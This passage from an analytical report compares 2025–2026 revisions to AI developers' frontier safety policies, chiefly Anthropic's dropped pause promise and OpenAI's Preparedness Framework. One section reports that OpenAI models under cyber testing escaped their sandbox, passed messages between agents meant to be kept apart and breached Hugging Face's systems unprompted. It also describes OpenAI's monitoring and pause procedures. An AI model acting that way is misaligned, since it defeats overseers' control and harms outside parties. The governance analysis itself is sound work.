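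So the texts support a legal duty to justify a change to the older policy only where the change also affects what the compliance document describes. In December 2025, Anthropic said the law ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". It was referring to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework, and was largely right about those. The statement does not cover the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

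A promise moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance document becomes easier to enforce, but it may also become vaguer. Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy included plans for security audits, with independent tests by well-known experts. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic states that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California could penalise Anthropic for having no independent review, but could hardly object to its choice of reviewers.

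### Anthropic's compliance changelog

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise more than the state laws require. OpenAI says it will record "changes and justifications for material updates" in a changelog and publish it within 30 days. Anthropic also promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days. California doesn't require a changelog, but it penalises developers for not following their own frameworks, so it could probably enforce these promises.

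OpenAI had published only one version of its document by the time of Zhu's study. Anthropic had published four, and the latest contains this record:

| Version | Date | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 19, 2025 | First version | None needed |
| 1.1 | March 2, 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories; first tiers for harmful manipulation | Better alignment with "evolving threat models and capability assessments" |
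| 1.2 | June 8, 2026 | Thresholds for automated research and for new chemical or biological weapons; terminology | Closer match to the threats, clarity, and consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 2 | July 24, 2026 | Threshold for automated research, again; terminology | Alignment with version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

These entries probably satisfy California's rule. They identify the thresholds that changed and give a reason for most of the changes, which is more than Google DeepMind's 2025 post did. But they describe the thresholds only as "revised", so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered them, and a closer match to the threats could justify either change.

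The reason for the July change is also circular, since Anthropic wrote both documents. To learn why the threshold moved, a reader has to look up the revision of the voluntary policy sixteen days earlier. The voluntary policy has the clearer public record of this change, because Anthropic published a redline for that revision but only a one-sentence entry for the compliance framework.

Readers could not fill the gap by comparing the texts, because when Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the portal where Anthropic hosts the framework. If developers redact anything, California requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep old versions public. The European AI Office should have a copy of every version that a signatory has approved under the Code, so it could compare them.

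The changelog also shows that the compliance document may reveal little about a change to the voluntary policy. Anthropic published version 1.1 of the compliance document six days after it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, but the changelog entry for version 1.1 doesn't mention the new policy.

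## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own

Anthropic replaced its entire voluntary policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company to having adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that commitment now depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic promises to hold back a dangerous model only in certain competitive situations, and otherwise to publish its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead.

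Anthropic did not publish a redline for this version. The changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement post, which never uses the word "pause". In the policy's introduction, Anthropic is more direct. It discusses what happens if one developer pauses and others don't, and writes of its own safety recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Someone who read both the post and the policy would know what had changed and in which direction, so the main change counts as announced.

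### Four reasons for the rewrite

In the post, Anthropic compared the old policy's results with what it had hoped for. It said some things had worked, since the ASL-3 standard had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic then gave four reasons for changing the rest.

One reason Anthropic gives is that the capability thresholds turned out to be much less clear than it had expected. Its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons. They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

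This is a reason to improve the tests or clarify the thresholds. It is a weaker reason to change what happens once a model crosses a threshold, because version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Ambiguity does make a pause harder to defend in public, though. Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act.

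Anthropic also cited governments' slow response. It had hoped they would act as models became more dangerous, but they had come to put competitiveness and growth first. It also said that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone.

The remaining reason best explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

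Whether that is right depends partly on how others would react to a pause. Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. If rivals had carried on, Anthropic would have fallen behind without any benefit. But a company that keeps up with careless rivals has to take some of the same risks, so the argument for not pausing holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than its own models do harm.

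### A delay that depends on competitors

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic pauses training if a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't yet in place | Anthropic delays a "highly capable" model in two competitive situations |
| Security against states | Required for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Failure to secure a model | Anthropic deletes the weights if interim measures won't work | No counterpart |
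| Cyberattack abilities | On a list for continuing investigation | No counterpart |
| Security audits | Plans for independent audits and for tests by well-known experts | No counterpart |
| When to test fully | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | No such trigger, but a Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The pause clause in version 2.2 covered only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had put in place in May 2025, so the clause had little remaining effect by 2026. The rewrite matters for more capable models. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it, and required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Together with the general commitment not to train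 or deploy without adequate safeguards, these requirements implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not meet the higher standard.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model or will have one imminently, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
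- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. We would expect this condition from the argument about competition, so that argument explains the edit's main structure.

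Anthropic's stated reason doesn't explain why the delay covers so few models. Suppose Anthropic built a model that could help a team design a new pandemic weapon but couldn't speed up AI research much, and no competitor was close to matching it. Anthropic would lose little of its lead by delaying the model, and the delay would keep a dangerous ability out of the world for longer. But that model isn't "highly capable" in the policy's sense, so Anthropic has not promised to delay it. Anthropic could have applied the first promise to every threshold in the policy without risking the outcome it fears.

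The burden of proof has also moved. Anthropic used to have to justify going ahead, but now it has to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

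### Whether the old promise was always conditional

Some defenders of the new version argue that little has changed, because Anthropic always reserved the right to loosen its policy if other developers did not keep similar commitments. The relevant clause in version 2.2 is the marginal-risk footnote, which Anthropic added in 2024. Under that footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass, a Capability Threshold" without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world.

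The defence is correct about version 2.2 but less correct about the 2023 policy, which allowed such a change only in an extreme emergency. Even in 2.2, the clause was an exception that Anthropic could use only after a particular event, which by its own account had not happened by February 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would not need an exception, instead of invoking this one.

Critics objected that the old text read as unconditional. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and they report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments as a result. Version 2.2 supports the complaint, since its executive summary states the commitment without mentioning competitors and the exception appears only in a footnote on page 13. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic itself writes that it had promised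 safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the defence that the promise was never unconditional.

The footnote already made an exception for careless competitors, which also weakens the official reason. If preparing for them was the aim, Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause, moved the exception into the main text and defined more precisely when it applied.

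### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, offered an answer to this in a long personal post on the day of the release. Anthropic did not adopt the post as its own explanation, so it isn't part of the revision account. In it, though, Karnofsky addresses the hardest question more directly than the official documents do.

Karnofsky mainly argues that the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company into a very costly pause, so staff felt great pressure to conclude that it had not. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. He also thought the higher standards were too far out of reach to give staff a useful target. By contrast, the ASL-3 standard for preventing misuse had been difficult but achievable,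 and it had got many teams to work on the same problem.

He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the exception, and decided against it. He expected this to happen while the evidence was still ambiguous, when an announcement would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals. He accepted that a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, but wasn't confident that anyone could specify them in advance.

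These reasons explain why Anthropic removed the promise instead of relying on the exception. Their emphasis also differs from that of the official reasons. In the post, Anthropic lists slow regulation among the developments that had undermined the old policy. Karnofsky wrote that slow regulation was not new and had not prompted the revision, which he saw mainly as correcting a faulty design. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

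The argument about distorted judgment also applies to the new policy, because declaring a model "highly capable" can still trigger a delay or an external review. The people who assess a model therefore face the same pressure at that threshold, the only one that still has consequences. A promise without burdensome consequences puts no such pressure on them, but it doesn't restrain the company either.

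Williams and Freund were at first mostly unhappy with version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They say Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and honour it, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise to pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency.

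### High security becomes a recommendation

Version 3.0 has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and another for what it thinks every developer should do. Protection against theft by states now appears only in the second column. Anthropic describes this protection as roughly Security Level 4 on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund treat this as equivalent to the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy.

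As evidence that such security is out of reach, Anthropic's post cites a RAND report which found that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise Level 5. But the minimum in version 2.2 was ASL-4, though it warned that the most dangerous research models might need more, and the post offers no comparable evidence about ASL-4. Karnofsky did address ASL-4, saying he saw no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed thieves within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by slowing the business almost as much.

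That is a serious drawback, and it explains why Anthropic would no longer promise the result. But the company could still have promised some of the effort. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which Anthropic could meet regardless of what its rivals did. Version 2.2 came close to this by estimating that ASL-3 security would take 5–10% of employees, but Version 3.0 gives no figure.

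Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in his review of version 3.0 that insider threats, which Anthropic had largely excluded in May 2025, were back in scope. At the threshold for automated research, a developer should be safe even from employees with "maximal levels of access", including its chief executive, but this standard too is in the column for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. That would help the company detect a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that one couldn't succeed.

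### The promise to delete model weights

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that it "will delete model weights" if it could not secure a model properly and no interim measure was adequate. If the problem was misuse by customers, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Version 3.0 contains neither promise, and the announcement post doesn't mention their removal.

The stated reasons explain part of this edit, because a company that no longer promises state-proof security can't sensibly promise to delete every model that lacks it. However, Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, whatever its competitors do. It could have kept deletion and withdrawal as the consequence of failing to meet that lower standard, which it had already shown it could meet at reasonable cost. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic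 would pause if it could not keep even its unconditional promises.

Anthropic had described deletion as a last resort that "should rarely be necessary", so the edit may never make a practical difference. The old clause mattered mainly because it gave managers a strong reason to have the safeguards ready in time.

### Edits that the reasons don't reach

Version 2.2 still had the 2024 list of abilities that needed "significant investigation" because Anthropic didn't yet know where to set a threshold. The only ability listed was cyberattacks, and the company hoped to publish updates on it about every six months. Version 3.0 has no such list and doesn't set a threshold for cyberattacks.

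Anthropic's complaint about unclear thresholds seems to favour keeping the list, which existed for abilities whose thresholds were unclear. Competition doesn't explain the cut either, since a company can test its own models for hacking skills without falling far behind. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this cut or for the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy gives this some support, because it now reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Focusing on severe risks would be a familiar and respectable reason, but Anthropic didn't give it for these cuts.

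Anthropic also removed the clause on security audits from its voluntary policy, leaving only a vaguer sentence in the companion compliance framework. Anthropic says it uses separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from its voluntary policy. This explains why the compliance framework has a clause on audits, but not why the voluntary policy no longer does. Anthropic's remark in version 3.0 that listing specific controls is "overly rigid" doesn't explain the removal either, because it refers to controls for future levels of capability, and the audit clause belonged to ASL-3, which Anthropic had already put into practice.

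The remaining cut concerns when Anthropic has to test a model thoroughly. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

Version 3.0 has no trigger tied to a model's growth. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it discusses that model separately. The schedule is stricter than before, because the old six-month trigger only started a process that would "ideally" end within about a month. But the rule is looser for models that improve quickly between reports. If Anthropic trained a much stronger model for its own use, it would have to publish something within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant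 extra risks, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

None of the four reasons explains why Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger. The company had warned in version 2.2 that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that it might adopt "another metric in a similar spirit". If Anthropic dropped the trigger because the metric had proved unreliable, it could have said so in 2026.

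Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations", in the sense that the protections themselves stay as strong. Anthropic promises to keep its weapons filters at least as robust as the original ones, and to replace any ASL-3 measure only with something equally good or better. But these cuts weakened the written requirements for some of the tests and audits that a company uses to find out whether its protections are adequate.

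Anthropic also dropped a threshold at a suspicious time, though the change doesn't seem to have spared it much work. Version 2.2 required a written case about misaligned goals for any model that could replace an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached this point, and it removed the threshold two weeks later. But it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to reach the threshold, and version 3.0 adds a category for that risk that applies as soon as sabotage is plausible.

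### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside reviewers

Anthropic added three requirements in return. It must write a Risk Report covering every model it has released and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report must describe the dangers, evidence and safeguards, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. These conditions are much stricter than those in the old footnote, which required only that Anthropic acknowledge the risk and try to persuade the government.

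The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and will report on its own progress. It will also "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't reach them.

External reviewers would read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are free to criticise the report and the company as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. No model met that description in February 2026. Karnofsky explained that nobody had much experience of such reviews, and that an unreasonable reviewer with access to secrets would be hard to answer in public. He hoped a firm commitment to later reviews would encourage suitable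 organisations to prepare.

Anthropic said it made these changes to increase transparency and accountability, which leaving the old text alone would not have done. That aim fully explains the additions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up the pause to make them. Karnofsky thought the Roadmap could not coexist with the old targets. He made a weaker claim about Risk Reports, saying only that they would have suffered from the same pressure on judgment.

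The value of the additions depends on how Anthropic carries them out, because the policy specifies little about quality. The early signs are fairly good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the company's argument about misaligned models into eight claims and has a section on its limitations. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic made that comparison itself, which illustrates Williams and Freund's complaint that the company is "grading its own homework".

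A Risk Report also does not replace a limit, because Anthropic could publish an honest report concluding that a model was dangerous, release the model anyway, and still comply with its policy.

### Four small revisions, with redlines

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, and published a redline each time.

| Version | Main edits | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | Definition of the automated-research threshold; statement that Anthropic may also pause in other situations | Readers had found the wording unclear | Unclear; the statement adds no duty |
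| 3.2 (April 29) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers | None | Stronger |
| 3.3 (May 26) | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Automated-research threshold again; who sees full Risk Reports; disclosure of redactions | A specific reason for most items | Mixed |

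Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the most informative changelog of the four. For example, Anthropic now promises complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It says some details are too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That reason explains why Anthropic restricted access, but sharing the reports with a fixed percentage of staff would have addressed the concern equally well, and 200 people will be a shrinking minority if the company keeps growing. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if the public version of a report leaves out too much.

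The April revision is harder to follow because Anthropic described it in two ways. On its website, Anthropic wrote that neither of the main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it agreed the edits were mostly clarifications but said the new threshold definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its "underlying intent". Outsiders can't test that reason, since only Anthropic knows what it intended.

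### A better match to the threat

In May, Anthropic moved a threshold for biological and chemical weapons and gave its best-known reason for such a change, which is that the new definition better fits the threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how). Under the February definition, a model crossed the higher of the two weapons thresholds if it could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May definition requires the model to replace the rare experts whose absence now stops such teams, across the work from designing the weapon to spreading it, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

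The new text describes a threat more precisely. It identifies the obstacle, puts the number of such experts at perhaps a few hundred, and describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. But the stated reason could have justified either a stricter or a looser threshold, and the edit made it stricter in some ways and looser in others. A model that gave a team a great deal of help without replacing the expert might have met the threshold in February but not in May.

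Anthropic gave other reasons for changing the automated-research threshold, and its July reason is unusually specific. The threshold is meant to detect the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which speed it up further. By July, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to still faster progress.

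Doubling the speed of progress is still a demanding test because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's new example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain has to bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

The July edit specified how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to its earlier rate. Anthropic wrote that it would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, because the two effects might keep cancelling out and progress might never accelerate.

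This explanation addresses the changed clause, and a reader who knew the threshold's purpose could have predicted it. It fits the danger of runaway progress well. But Anthropic also uses the threshold to decide when its work depends so heavily on models that outsiders should check its conclusions. In the same table, it warns that AI systems at that threshold might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. That danger grows as the company relies more on AI, even if progress doesn't speed up. Anthropic could have kept its new definition for measuring acceleration and also required an external review once AI did most of its research.

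Anthropic also changed the baseline. In February, it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. It now uses both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Since the fastest pace is higher than the average, the threshold may be harder to reach. Google DeepMind had also removed the dates from its baseline in 2025, but Anthropic's version has an advantage over the phrase "historical rates" because it excludes progress to which AI contributed significantly. This prevents an acceleration caused by AI from gradually becoming the new normal.

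These definitions affect what a report has to cover. Each change to the "highly capable" threshold also changes when Anthropic's strictest remaining commitments apply, because its promise to delay and its duty to arrange an external review both depend on whether a model meets that threshold.

### The pause in November 2026

Version 3.4 of the policy was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. Although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its October Roadmap also included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development across the field, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace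 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The pause is evidence that Anthropic was still willing to stop in some cases after dropping the promise. It fits the statement Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require it. It could also fit the promise to delay if Anthropic believed it had a highly capable model and a clear lead. An outsider can't tell from the pause alone which applies.

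Whether a pause is required or voluntary affects how long it has to last. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". If the promise to delay applies, Anthropic has to wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

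## 2026: revisions by Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI's announced rewrite

Four other developers published new versions of their frameworks in the first half of 2026: Microsoft in February, Meta and Google DeepMind in April, and xAI at the end of June. In August, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework and gave its reasons, but it appears not to have released a new version by early December.

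Zhu compared each of the four new versions with its predecessor, commitment by commitment, and found very different mixes of edits.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Announced | Partly announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (February) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Meta, version 2 (April) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
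| xAI (June) | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account | No account |

### "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta's framework sets a measure for each level of risk. For high-risk models, the measure changed from "Do not release" in version 1.1 to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. Meta quotes both phrases in its changelog, so readers can tell from the changelog alone which rule changed and that it became looser. Google DeepMind was much less direct the year before, when it described a set of partly looser thresholds as "sharpened".

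Neither phrase explains why Meta made the change. One possible reason is a change in how it releases its models. A flat ban suits a company that publishes weights, because users may remove the safeguards. If Meta now expected to host its most capable models itself, it could keep the safeguards in place, and a rule allowing release with safeguards would make sense. But this would justify the looser rule only for hosted models, and Meta could have kept "Do not release" for the weights.

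Or Meta may have concluded, as OpenAI had in 2025, that safeguards can reduce a model's risk without reducing its abilities. That would explain the direction of Meta's edit. If so, readers would also expect a demanding standard for the mitigations, because the safety of a release now depends on them.

If the old "Do not release" measure applied whatever safeguards Meta added, the edit removed the framework's main limit on high-risk models. But if Meta could already release such a model once safeguards had lowered the risk, as OpenAI could under its first framework, the new wording mostly makes an existing option more explicit.

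Meta made more than twice as many new commitments (57) as changes to old ones. The additions broaden the framework, but their number doesn't measure how strictly it binds the company, because Zhu counts even a clause with "may" as a commitment. California's law, in force since January, may account for some of the additions. A simple count also gives the release rule, which determines what happens to a dangerous model, the same weight as any single addition.

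Meta does not appear to have used its changelog to publicize favorable changes and hide unfavorable ones. It left 54 of its 81 material changes without a full announcement. Only 24 changes altered an old commitment, so at least 30 new commitments lacked a full announcement, while Meta printed the old and new versions of its release rule word for word.

### Microsoft's six items

Microsoft cited new legal rules as a reason for its February revision. Those rules could explain the 12 of 21 material changes that added or tightened a commitment, but they are a poor explanation for the other nine, such as the longer interval between reviews of the framework.

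Microsoft's six general items could not describe 21 changes in much detail. Zhu found that 13 of the changes were unannounced, a larger share than in any other revision published with an account of its changes. Even the item on "update cadence" does not indicate that Microsoft weakened its promise to publish updates as soon as it adopts them.

Microsoft fully announced only three changes of any kind, so at least nine of the 12 additions and strengthenings, which reflect well on it, also lacked a full announcement. As with Anthropic's 2024 changelog, most of the gaps seem more likely to come from haste or too much summarising than from a wish to hide bad news.

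### Google DeepMind adds more than it loosens

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened ten commitments, added 11 and weakened six. The company explained the changes in a bulleted list, instead of the continuous prose it had used for version 3.0. It fully announced 14 changes, of which at most six can have been weakenings, so most of them made the framework stricter or added something to it.

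Google DeepMind's account of its changes was also more complete than its previous one. The company did not mention 13 of the 32 material changes in version 3.0, but omitted only three of the 27 in version 3.1. It therefore mentioned at least the general area of three or more of the six weakenings in version 3.1. In 2025 it had fully announced none of its 17 weakenings.

The bullet points may have helped, since a writer listing items is less likely to skip a page of the document. But Google DeepMind also had more improvements to report this time, and a developer that lists only its improvements looks more candid when they make up most of the revision. Because the company changed both the form of its account and the direction of its edits, one revision can't show which made the difference. A bulleted account of a revision that mostly loosened the framework would be a better test.

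### xAI drops a number

xAI published its fifth text on June 30. Zhu counts 24 weakenings in it, more than in xAI's three earlier revisions put together. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement explaining any of them, as with every previous xAI revision.

One of the edits in the June text replaced a numerical limit with a qualitative criterion. The December 2025 text required a model's dishonesty rate to stay below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will make statements that contradict its own beliefs.

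The old limit was lenient, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass. But an outsider could compare a published score with the limit and say whether xAI had kept its promise. The company has to interpret a qualitative criterion before anyone can say whether a model meets it.

There are good reasons xAI might have removed the limit, but the revised text would have reflected each of them. If xAI thought the limit too lax, it could have lowered it. If the test had become too easy or too familiar to its models, it could have named a better one. If it thought that no single score captures honesty, it could have kept the number as a minimum and added a broader judgment. It is also possible that Grok's results were close to the limit, which readers would most want to know. Since xAI gave no reason, readers cannot tell which of these explanations applies.

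### What OpenAI's framework left for later

OpenAI's second framework, published in April 2025, did not yet specify sufficient safeguards for Critical models, its most dangerous level. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard". It expected to do this before any model reached that level, but did not commit to doing so.

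### The July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

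The models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also wrote files to it and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. This description comes from OpenAI's own investigation, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of these actions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported.

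OpenAI had warned in version 2 that a model with High cyber ability and enough autonomy might bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control over every other risk. But the rules required protections against a High model's misaligned behaviour only before large-scale internal deployment, not throughout development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but the rules did not clearly cover the situation in which the models escaped, because a safety test in an isolated environment is arguably not a deployment.

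### The reasons OpenAI gave for a rewrite

Weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the breach, its assessment of Astra and rapid progress in its research, and wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

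OpenAI planned to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment" and to "better reflect" the abilities of future models and the environments they work in.

OpenAI's appeal to experience is much more informative than the "lessons learned" that developers usually cite, because OpenAI described what had gone wrong. Someone who knew the old text and how the breach happened would expect stricter rules for training and testing, starting below the Critical level. The wish to "better reflect" future models is far less informative, since it would fit either a lower or a higher threshold.

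OpenAI also said it had already expanded its monitoring. It had previously monitored mainly its internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

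For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

On August 7, OpenAI paused the activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Separately, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until August 28. Some work on Astra continued throughout. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

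OpenAI did not stop all development, although "halt further development" would naturally seem to require that. The rule applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI published a list of new controls on the day it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating, so work that met those controls could arguably continue. OpenAI had also not yet formally decided that Astra was Critical when it made these choices. The company's safety leaders told reporters that they had followed the required procedure, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework.

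OpenAI therefore probably followed the letter of its rule, but the rule required very little. Version 2 does not specify how detailed the safeguards for a Critical model must be, where OpenAI must write them down, or who must agree that they are good enough. OpenAI can end a halt by publishing a list of safeguards, and it decides whether the list meets "a Critical standard" that it has not defined.

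OpenAI applied the threshold itself more strictly. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. It also used two previously unknown flaws while working on a set of 20 recently disclosed ones. OpenAI did not argue that a browser and an operating system fall short of the "many" hardened systems in the definition, though a company trying to avoid the label could have.

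OpenAI never published the expected update to the framework. When it announced the Critical rating, it linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. It had sixteen months to write the missing standard before Astra's test results arrived. The omission may be excusable, since rules written before anyone has built such a model can turn out badly, as Anthropic found with some of its early thresholds. But OpenAI does not mention the expected update in its posts of August 7, August 18 or September 1, so readers don't know whether it changed its mind or ran out of time.

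### Releasing a Critical model under the old text

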